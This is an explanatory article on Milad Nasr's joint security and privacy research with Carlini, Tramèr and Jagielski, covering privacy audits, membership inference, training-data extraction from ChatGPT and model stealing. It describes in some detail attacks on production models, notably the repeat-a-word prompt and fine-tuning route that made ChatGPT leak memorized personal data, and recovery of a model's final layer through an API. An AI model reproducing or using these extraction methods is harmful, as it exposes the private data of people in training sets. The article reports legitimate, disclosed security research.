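# Milad Nasr's work with Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Matthew Jagielski

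## The four researchers and how they came to work together

Milad Nasr is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning. Much of his work since 2021 consists of attacks, in which he and his coauthors try to defeat an AI model, or a measure meant to protect one, and publish the results. His most frequent coauthors in those years have been Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Matthew Jagielski, and the four wrote ten papers together between October 2022 and May 2025. Some of the papers measure how much private training data a model leaks, and others attack commercial systems such as ChatGPT or the safety training of language models.

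Nasr was already publishing on computer security in 2016, so it is unclear how much of his research agenda comes from the group. Part of the answer lies in what he was doing before he joined and what the other three had already started.

### Judging a protection by attacking it

The four judge a protection by building the strongest attack they can against it and reporting how often the attack works, a method one can call attack-first evaluation. The usual alternative is a static evaluation, in which the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks and counts how many succeed. Static tests take little effort and are easy to repeat, but a defense can pass simply because nobody designed the listed attacks to beat it. For example, a filter that rejects any message containing one of fifty forbidden phrases will stop every attack that uses those phrases, but an attacker who learns how the filter works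 can get past it by rewording the request. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defense is called an adaptive attack.

The convention of assuming that the attacker knows the defense goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Designs leak through staff, publications or patient probing, and a system that depends on a secret design fails everywhere once the secret is out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that if the tester's attacker is ignorant or short of computing power, a good score may reflect the attacker's limits and not the strength of the defense. They therefore grant the attacker plenty of computation too, and they do not count a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day.

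The drawback of this convention is that the results describe the worst case. A 95% success rate for a well-equipped adaptive attacker is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user will get through, and Nasr and colleagues say clearly that they are not trying to measure how hard a given defense is to break.

Most of the defenses the group attacks are heuristic, meaning that experiments or intuition support them but no proof limits what any attacker can do. The main exception in privacy research is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that caps how much any one training example can change the output of a training procedure. Training with this guarantee takes longer and usually produces a worse model. Developers therefore often prefer heuristics, which have to be tested to find out whether they work.

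A production model is a model that a company offers to customers, usually through a programming interface (API) that accepts inputs and returns outputs but hides the model's internal numbers, called weights. An attacker may know roughly how such a system works but can attack it only by sending queries.

### Four careers

Carlini earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and went straight to Google Brain, an AI research group that Google later merged into DeepMind. He writes on his home page, *Nicholas Carlini*, that most of his work develops attacks that demonstrate security and privacy risks. In March 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He planned to stay for a year, and his name was still on Anthropic's research posts in May 2026.

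Tramèr, the academic of the four, was at Stanford in 2020 and at ETH Zurich by 2025. Jagielski wrote his doctorate at Northeastern University under Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, then joined Google. His home page, *Matthew Jagielski*, lists him on a team led by Andreas Terzis, another regular coauthor. That page has no news after 2023, but *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, May 2025) still lists him at Google DeepMind.

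Nasr studied computer engineering at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran and moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2015, where Amir Houmansadr supervised his graduate work. By May 2025 he was at Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published that October, lists him at OpenAI, with Carlini at Anthropic and Tramèr at ETH Zurich. In March 2026, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which presented a dataset for training models to resist hostile instructions, still listed him as an OpenAI author.

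Judging by two bylines, Nasr seems to have since moved again, to Anthropic, and to be working alongside Carlini once more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published about its own model on April 7, 2026, lists him in the first group of authors. A second post with his name followed in May. Both come from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models could do in the wrong hands, and Anthropic describes the team's blog as a home for its own research.

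Three of the four researchers worked at Google, which helps to explain how the collaboration began. But Nasr and Carlini were still writing together in October 2025, by which time they worked at rival companies, so a shared employer does not explain why the work continued.

### What Nasr brought with him

Nasr's early papers are about the internet. His curriculum vitae from his last years as a student lists several on getting around censorship and one, from 2018, on attacking Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom by relaying traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. The Tor paper uses deep learning for flow correlation, which means matching traffic that enters such a network with traffic that leaves it. From 2017 he also worked on MassBrowser, a volunteer-run tool for reaching blocked websites.

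Nasr turned to the privacy of machine learning in 2018, working with Houmansadr and Reza Shokri. In a paper published in 2019, they attacked deep learning models with membership inference, which means determining whether a given example was in a model's training data. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, for example, learning that someone's record was among them reveals private information about that person. In another paper, they proposed adversarial regularization, a heuristic defense against membership inference. Nasr's later paper *The Attacker Moves Second* named defenses of this general type as one of the areas where weak testing had made protection look easier than it is.

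In Isfahan, Nasr belonged to a laboratory for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what an opponent chooses, and his student home page lists game theory among his three research interests. Between 2016 and 2019 he applied it to censorship, in papers on where to place hidden relays and how to hand out proxy addresses when the censor is also requesting them. In such models, the defender has to expect the opponent to respond to the defense. Adaptive attacks on language models did not necessarily grow out of this work, but Nasr was already familiar with the idea of an opponent who adapts when he encountered it in machine learning.

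Before 2021, Nasr had already studied privacy attacks and strategic opponents, and he had built defenses as well as attacks. He had not yet worked on large language models or attacked companies' production models.

### What the other three had already begun

In December 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Carlini, Tramèr, Jagielski and nine others, showed that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Nasr was not an author of the paper.

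Many researchers at the time thought that such leaks came from overfitting, when a model does much better on its training examples than on new ones. GPT-2 hardly overfits, since its error on training text was only about 10% lower than on unseen text. Carlini and colleagues accepted that this was true on average and looked for exceptions. They had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text using three sampling methods, then ranked the results by six measures of how likely the text was. They were looking for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a comparison, such as a second language model, did. This helped separate common phrases, which are probable under any model, from text such as a stranger's phone number, which should be probable only under a model that was trained on it.

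They took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations, 1,800 in all, and over 600 were exact copies of training text. In the best combination, 67% of the candidates were exact copies. One passage contained a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address.

The paper also defined a string of text as extractable if some prompt exists for which the string is the model's most likely continuation. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it is extractable and occurs in at most k of the training documents. Memorizing a private address with k = 1 is more troubling than memorizing the spelling of a common word, which has a very large k. The authors found extractable strings that appeared in only one document, and they found that larger models memorized more than smaller ones.

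Several features of this study return in the group's later work. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, only the ability to send queries and see the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. OpenAI, the model's developer, took part by confirming which passages were in the training data. The researchers also distinguished measures that carry a guarantee, such as differentially private training, from measures that help without one, such as removing duplicate documents. They chose GPT-2 because the model and the web pages it was trained on were public, which kept the harm small, but they would not have that option with production models.

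Other parts of the program were also in place by 2020. Jagielski had published a privacy audit with Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea that used attacks to test how private a differentially private training method is in practice. He and Carlini had worked on model stealing, which recovers a model's hidden parameters by querying it. With Ilya Mironov, they copied small networks layer by layer, to about 30 bits of precision. Carlini was already breaking defenses by 2018, when he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner showed that most of the defenses against manipulated inputs at one major conference that year did not work.

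### The joint papers

Nasr worked first with Carlini, then with Tramèr and last with Jagielski, according to the dates on *Milad Nasr*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp. His first paper with Carlini, on which he was first author, appeared in January 2021 and used attacks to test differentially private training. Nasr had been an intern at Google Brain the summer before, while Carlini worked there, which is the likeliest explanation of how they met, although Nasr's CV does not confirm it. His first paper with Tramèr, on membership inference, followed in December 2021, after a second Google internship that fall. The first paper by all four appeared in October 2022 and dealt with filters that stop a language model from repeating its training text verbatim.

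By then the others were an established team. dblp's *Nicholas Carlini* page lists at least seven papers that Carlini, Tramèr and Jagielski had written together without Nasr, including one on auditing differential privacy and several on memorization. Nasr joined them to work on membership inference, which he had already studied for three years.

Nasr's page listed nine papers by all four researchers in May 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one work. Carlini's page lists a tenth, from the same month. Six of the ten date from 2023, when the group studied image generators, privacy audits, the safety training of language models and the extraction of training data from ChatGPT. Only one, on stealing a layer of a production model, dates from 2024. The count excludes the October 2025 study of twelve defenses because Jagielski did not take part. ML Anthology's *Nasr, Milad*, a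 list of his machine-learning conference papers, has no later paper by all four.

The four regularly worked with other researchers. Christopher Choquette-Choo is an author of seven of the ten papers, Daphne Ippolito of six and Katherine Lee of at least five. Jamie Hayes and Thomas Steinke each coauthored more than one of the papers on audits. Nasr also published without the other three. His dblp page lists some 35 works from January 2021 to May 2025, and about two thirds have at least one of the three as a coauthor. He wrote most of the others with Houmansadr or Prateek Mittal, including papers on further privacy defenses.

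The tenth paper also changed the subject, from attacks on models to attacks that criminals could carry out with them. It starts from the premise that an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Criminals therefore aim at popular software and treat every victim alike. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued that language models would lower the cost of finding flaws in obscure programs and raise the profit per victim by tailoring the extortion to each one. They tested models by having them search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A model found over 600 passwords with more than 95% precision, while a conventional scanning tool found about 300 with just under 70%. The model's search cost $60 to $100 and the tool's $1.50, so whether using a model was worthwhile for a criminal depended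 on the price of models, which was falling.

In May 2025 the authors still rated language models below expert humans at exploiting flaws. A year later Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could use 21 of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to run code of its choice.

### Nasr in his own words

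There is little evidence of Nasr's own reasons for working with the other three, and interviews and recorded talks are hard to find. His CV lists the titles of six invited talks between 2018 and 2021. Two of these, given in 2019 and early 2020, before he had published anything with Carlini, were about how deep learning models leak membership information. The UMass Amherst seminar schedule for April 14, 2025 lists his name, his employer (Google) and "Topic TBD".

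Carlini has explained at length why he left DeepMind. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that research on the flaws of machine learning should be "open by default", that DeepMind's leadership did not share this belief, and that getting papers approved there had become much harder. Nasr left DeepMind within months of Carlini and may have had the same reasons, but Carlini wrote only about his own, and Nasr does not appear to have given any in public.

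## Testing privacy protections by attacking them

Nasr's first paper with Carlini, *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), extended Jagielski's 2020 privacy audit to stronger attackers. Nasr later wrote a second audit with Carlini, Tramèr and Jagielski, and a third with Jagielski. In the same years he helped attack privacy defenses that come with no proof.

### Turning an attack into a measurement

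Two rates measure how well membership inference works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members (examples in the training data) that the attacker correctly identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members.

Differential privacy limits every such attack at once. Take a randomized training procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

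Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the output reveals nothing about whether the example was included. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplies the permitted ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.7, so useful guarantees have an ε in the low single digits. δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000.

To get from this definition to an audit, let D contain the target example and D′ lack it, and let S be all the outputs that lead the attacker to guess "member". The probability on the left is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

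ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attacker identifies 50% of members with a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the developer had claimed an ε of 2, either the proof or the code must contain a mistake. A low result is harder to interpret, because the proof gives an upper limit on leakage but the audit gives only a lower limit, and a better attack might have found more.

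Real audits add confidence intervals because the two rates are only estimates. In one test, Nasr and his coauthors had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2% after 1,000 trials. Putting those figures into the formula gives an ε of about 2.1. But that FPR means two errors in 1,000, and another run could easily have produced five or six. Once they allowed for this at 95% confidence, the bound fell to 0.31. Even an attacker who is right in all 1,000 trials can't establish a bound above 5.60, because the true error rate could still be about 0.4%.

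### Six attackers of increasing power

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, using gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. DP-SGD limits each example's influence by clipping its gradient to a maximum length, and then adds random noise.

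The proof that DP-SGD is private assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can insert their own gradients. Most real attackers see only the finished model, so many researchers suspected that DP-SGD was much safer in practice than its ε suggested. Carlini was one of them, and had argued in earlier work that a language model trained with an ε of 100,000 might be safe.

Nasr and colleagues tested this by building six attackers, each more powerful than the last. The weakest adds a random example to the dataset and checks the finished model's error on it. It reached a lower bound on ε of 0.31 against a model trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with a proven ε of 4. The second attacker designs a malicious example, and the third also sees every intermediate model, which helped only slightly. The fourth changes the malicious example at every step. For a model trained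 on shopping records with a proven ε of 2, this raised the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.37. The fifth attacker inserts a gradient directly.

The sixth attacker controls the whole dataset. The researchers filled it with examples that the untrained model already labeled perfectly, so that ordinary examples produced no gradients to hide the planted one. They also set the learning rate to zero, which kept the noise from disturbing later steps. The privacy guarantee has to hold even under these conditions, though nobody would train a useful model this way. This attacker reached 3.6 out of a possible 4.

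For years, theorists had used better mathematics to lower the proven ε of DP-SGD without changing the algorithm. The result matters to them because the attack nearly reached the proven bound, so lowering it further would require a new algorithm or assuming a weaker attacker. The paper matters to developers because it refuted the general claim that a huge ε is safe, including Carlini's version of it, though it left open how much a realistic attacker can learn.

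### Audits that need fewer models

An audit that trains a model thousands of times takes far too much computation for large models. It also gave poor results on ordinary data. Even with planted gradients, the 2021 method found an ε below 1 on CIFAR-10 when the proven value was 8. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), by all four researchers and four others, addressed both problems.

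Their main idea was to use what the auditor already knows about the noise. The general definition of differential privacy covers any algorithm, so an audit based on it has to observe very rare events to get a tight answer. But DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. This lets the auditor work out the tails of the curve from a moderate number of ordinary observations, much as one can estimate how rare very tall people are from the average and spread of heights.

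In the simplest case, planting an example shifts the bell curve by some distance μ, and the auditor estimates

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

FNR is the share of members that the attacker misses, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A known formula then turns μ into ε. In a worst-case test, this method gave a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, compared with the 100 million needed when using the general definition.

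The audit also saves computation by collecting observations during training. At each step, the auditor prepares one batch with a planted gradient, called a canary, and one without, then measures how closely each noisy update lines up with the canary. A single training run has thousands of steps, so it yields thousands of observations. The whole audit takes about as much computation as two training runs.

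For a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, Nasr and colleagues found a lower bound of 7.1 with a Bayesian estimate and 5.8 with a stricter confidence interval. Audits based on the general definition gave 5.1 and 3.6, respectively, on the same model.

A tight audit can also reveal programming errors. The authors planted three bugs in DP-SGD code that claimed an ε of 1.27, basing them on mistakes that programmers really make:

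- In the first, the code clipped the gradients after averaging them, when it should have clipped each one before. Every audit noticed a violation, but only the new one showed that the privacy was gone altogether, with a bound above 35.
- The second drew its noise from only 100 possible patterns. A similar mistake had appeared in the official example code for JAX, a Google programming library. Both audits based on the general (ε, δ) definition missed the bug, although one other earlier method caught it.
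- The third added too little noise. The new audit detected this when the true ε was 1.57, while the older ones still missed it at 2.17.

These tests had known answers, so they show that the audit can catch such errors but not how common the errors are. Tramèr had already used a weaker audit to expose an error in another team's published implementation.

In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) reduced the number of models an auditor must train to one. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each flip and may skip any that are uncertain. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98% for an ε of 4. If the auditor is right more often than the claimed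 ε allows, by more than chance can explain, the audit has disproved the claim.

Tramèr and others had suggested in 2021 that auditors could test many examples at once. Because examples in the same run affect one another, nobody had proved that the resulting statistics were valid until Steinke and colleagues did so. They planted 5,000 canaries in CIFAR-10 and found lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At an ε of 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

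These bounds are much looser than those of the two-run audit. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the mathematical analysis, which must cover contrived algorithms that occasionally leak many examples at once. In a simulation with a true ε of 4.38, the auditor guessed 1,439 of 1,510 flips correctly but could prove only that ε was at least 2.68.

The one-run audit was still in use in 2026. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) covers how to design its canaries, and *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) cites "Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run".

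### How realistic the attackers are

The tightest results all come from auditors who watch every training step and plant gradients. Some real attackers can do both, such as a malicious participant in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in their own updates. But a company that trains a model privately and releases only the final version faces a much weaker attacker.

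Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 models, half of them with a canary in the data, and examined only the finished models. The proven ε was 8, but they measured about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and nothing meaningful on a dataset of random images. It is unclear whether the proven bound is too loose or the attacks are too weak.

Later work suggests that weak attacks are at least part of the explanation. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) also examined only finished models, but they started training from the worst possible initial weights, which the guarantee permits. With a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and 6.48 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary attacker doesn't choose the initial weights either, so these results don't settle how much an ordinary attacker could learn.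 *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits without access to the training steps may understate the real risk.

Upper and lower bounds on privacy loss can be far apart. *The Last Iterate Advantage*, a later paper by Steinke, Nasr, Jagielski and others, looks for a useful estimate between them and proposes a heuristic analysis of DP-SGD. So Nasr doesn't reject heuristics in principle. Such an estimate can be informative as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee.

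### Scoring attacks by their confident guesses

Most defenses have no proven ε for an auditor to check, and researchers judge them by how well membership inference works against them. The result depends heavily on how they score the attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien, Nasr, Tramèr and colleagues argued that the usual score, average accuracy, was the wrong one.

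They compared two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of some people's privacy and the second is useless.

A simple membership inference attack predicts that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 model, this attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate among the 1% of examples that looked most like members. It was good at recognizing non-members, which poses little threat to privacy. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This measures the share of members an attack can identify while wrongly flagging almost no non-members.

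The simple attack fails because some examples are harder than others. A model may have a low error on a typical photo of a ship without ever having seen it, and a high error on an odd one that it trained on. The authors' own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), corrects for this by asking what the model's confidence would look like in each case:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data, half of them with the target example and half without.
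2. For each shadow model, the attacker records the confidence p in the example's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that saw the example and another to those that didn't.
4. Finally, the attacker queries the real model and divides the likelihood of its answer under the first curve by the likelihood under the second. A high ratio points to membership.

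With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier attack found 2.2%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, it found 27.6%, up from 7.4%. The gain was much smaller for a language model trained on Wikipedia text, from 1.1% to 1.4%. The computation needed to train so many shadow models is also a serious obstacle for larger language models, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the standard test as often impractical for this reason.

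In 2021, the group conjectured that clipping gradients might protect privacy even without noise. Nasr and colleagues disproved this in 2023, when they tested clipping alone and found lower bounds on ε between 23 and 41, which amounts to no protection.

### Defenses without a guarantee

In 2022, ICML, a major machine-learning conference, gave an Outstanding Paper Award to *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), a paper on dataset condensation. This technique replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that is meant to be nearly as useful. Dong, Zhao and Lyu argued that condensation also protects the privacy of the people in the original data.

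 The comparison at the center of their case was with a much cruder method, which simply trains on a random 1% of the data.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that this comparison was wrong. Dong and colleagues had reported an attack advantage of 92.8% against the crude method, on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect. But they had measured it on a set in which half the examples were in the 1% sample, while they tested condensation on the full data. Measured on the full data, the crude method's figure was 1.6%. Condensation scored 1.06%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, so the difference was not significant.

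Condensation also lowered accuracy to 59%, while DP-SGD reached 61% on the same network with a proven ε of 8. The attack did slightly better against DP-SGD, at 2.8%, but the reply puts the difference within the margin of error. The reply also includes a worst case, in which one class of images had either one example or two. Inspecting the trained model showed every time whether the second example had been there.

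The four researchers' first joint paper tested another heuristic, filters against verbatim output, which some companies had already deployed. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocks every exact copy of training data and showed that the model still leaked memorized information. Slightly altered prompts that asked for a change of style could extract it, and sometimes the original prompts worked too. The filter worked as intended, but text can reveal private information even if a few characters differ from the original. The paper concludes that exact copying is too narrow a definition of memorization.

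Nasr's own defenses have not held up well under this kind of testing. In October 2021, two months before LiRA appeared, he and several coauthors proposed SELENA in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model to imitate them, using, for each example, only the outputs of models that were not trained on it. Nasr and his coauthors added this imitation stage because the first stage alone was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They reported that SELENA lowered accuracy by at most 3.9%.

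Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested SELENA and four other defenses on CIFAR-10. They left out several older defenses that earlier attacks had beaten, including the adversarial training approach Nasr had worked on as a student. They also revised the scoring method Tramèr had proposed with Carlini and Nasr. Even at a low FPR, a score for a whole dataset can hide a severe privacy leak for one person. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of all members but found the most vulnerable one 99.9% of the time. The new tests therefore used canaries that imitate the most vulnerable examples.

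SELENA was vulnerable when the data contained similar images. For any given example, the final model learns only from models that weren't trained on it, but one of them may have been trained on a near-duplicate. If that duplicate has the wrong label, the error can pass into the final model and reveal that the duplicate was in the data. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 13.8% of mislabeled images, and 52.7% when each had a near-duplicate that was in the data half the time. When the near-duplicate was always in the data, the attack was almost perfect. SELENA's developers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

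None of the five defenses protected the most vulnerable examples. The baseline for comparison was DP-SGD with so little noise that its proven ε was above 100 million, which is worthless as a guarantee. The heuristic defenses of similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much. SELENA was slightly more accurate than this version of DP-SGD, at 92% to 93% compared with 91%, but it also leaked far more.

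## Attacks on commercial models and their disclosure

In most of the privacy tests described so far, the researchers trained the models themselves and knew what was in the data. They had neither advantage with production models. The flaws they found also affected customers, so they had to decide whom to tell and when to publish.

### Getting training data out of ChatGPT

In July 2023, Nasr noticed that ChatGPT produced surprising output when he asked it to repeat one word over and over. He and Carlini confirmed that some of this output was text from the model's training data. They published the attack that November, with Tramèr, Jagielski and six others, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023).

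Nasr and his coauthors distinguish two kinds of memorization. A training example is discoverably memorized if the model completes it correctly when given its actual beginning. It is extractably memorized if an attacker without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Discoverable memorization is easier to measure, but measuring it requires the training data, and a model may have memorized text that no outsider would ever find a prompt to extract.

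In earlier measurements, many models had discoverably memorized about 1% of their training data, but the 2020 attack on GPT-2 had recovered only about 0.00001% of that model's. Either attackers were bad at extracting training data, or they were extracting plenty of it and couldn't recognize it. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues tested open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with short snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and searched the training data for matches. Between 0.2% and 1.4% of the output was memorized text, depending on the model, which showed that the old attack had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify.

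They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, matched exactly. To choose this threshold, they looked for accidental overlaps between the training data and news articles that journalists wrote later. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team searched for the model's outputs in nine terabytes of web text merged from four public datasets. This gives a lower bound on memorization, because the search misses any memorized text that isn't in those datasets. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, while the automatic search had found only 70.

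Under the ordinary attack, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to memorized passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model not tuned for conversation. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. One answer contained a real person's email signature, with contact details.

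This attack raised the rate of memorized output about 150-fold. For $200, the team extracted over 10,000 different training examples, the longest of them more than 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal information. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte of training data, but this assumes that further queries to ChatGPT would keep revealing new memorized text as they do for GPT-Neo, a much smaller model.

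Nobody knows exactly why repetition had this effect. Developers usually pack several documents into one training example, separated by a special marker, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one word acts like such a marker and makes the model start afresh. In an open model, LLaMA 7B, they found that the internal signals for a repeated token became similar to those for the marker that begins a text. However, LLaMA stopped repeating the word without revealing training data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

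OpenAI had put ChatGPT through alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests. Nasr and his colleagues concluded that this training had hidden the memorization without removing it. Their best evidence is a test with the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. When they prompted ChatGPT normally with the beginning of each passage, it produced the next 50 tokens only 3.5% of the time, though it had written all of these passages under attack. The related model without conversational tuning succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot would therefore have missed the leak. The researchers recommend also testing the underlying base model, which outsiders could not do because OpenAI had not released it.

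*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, raises the number of training examples extracted by the $200 attack to 27,171. It also adds an attack that uses fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a company's model further on their own examples. The researchers spent $3 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples, which taught it to complete text instead of chatting. Memorized passages then made up about 4% of its output, or 17% if the fine-tuning examples were passages the researchers had extracted earlier. The method also worked on GPT-4.

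Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular texts. When they gave the model the openings of excerpts from copyrighted books, it reproduced at least the next 50 tokens for 4% of the excerpts. The repetition attack was much weaker on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where $113 of queries yielded text from 23 training documents. Nasr and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had patched the repetition attack but that the fine-tuning attack would be harder to stop without significant changes to the service.

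Earlier in 2023, the four and several colleagues had also extracted about 100 training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it with one person's name, it produced a nearly identical copy of a training photograph of that person.

### Stealing a model's last layer

In 2024 the group turned to attacks on models' secret weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model's width can be calculated from the scores it uses to choose the next token. The model's final layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden state. The width is the length of that list. Companies often keep it secret because it can help outsiders estimate the model's total size.

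Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and suppose the final layer computes the four scores as a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 5) |

The scores for C are exactly twice the scores for A minus the scores for B. The scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of the scores for A and B, because two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore work out that the width is 2.

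The same argument holds in general. Let H be a matrix whose columns are the hidden states for many prompts, and let W be the final layer's weight matrix. The collected scores form the matrix Q = W · H. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others, and in the toy example it is 2. The rank of Q cannot exceed the width h, however large the vocabulary is, and in practice it equals h once the attacker has collected at least h outputs.

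Real models round their numbers, so the combinations are never exact. The researchers therefore looked for the point after which more outputs add only rounding noise. This gave the known width to within 1 on five of six open models. On the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An attacker can also use these scores to recover the final layer, W, but not exactly. If the toy model doubled its hidden numbers and halved the weights in W, its scores would not change, so no attacker could tell the two versions apart. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover W only up to a transformation of this general kind.

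No commercial API returned complete scores, but those of OpenAI and Google had options that revealed enough to reconstruct them. Using the attack, the researchers found that OpenAI's older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered their whole final layers for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, but did not do so.

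The authors concede that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer and that they see no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Their point was that model stealing could recover exact information from a large commercial model, whereas earlier precise attacks had worked only on small networks.

The others seem to have contributed more than Nasr to this research on model stealing. He is ninth of the paper's fourteen authors. Tramèr had published on model stealing in 2016, and Jagielski and Carlini had both copied small networks before Nasr joined them. But for the ChatGPT attack, according to the list of contributions, Nasr discovered the flaw and built the system that generated terabytes of text from 17 models. Carlini built the collection of web text and the method for searching it.

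### Telling the companies

Security researchers usually tell the affected company about a flaw and give it time to act before publishing, a practice called responsible disclosure. Nasr found the ChatGPT flaw on July 11, 2023. The team reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days, a standard period in software security, before publishing. They also shared their results with the developers of the other models they studied.

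Journalists who tried the attack after publication got different results. ChatGPT refused the request in a test for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. In Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses*, a reporter asked the chatbot to repeat "reply" forever and got someone's name and Skype ID. The researchers reported the flaw on August 30, which Engadget mistakenly gave as the date of OpenAI's patch.

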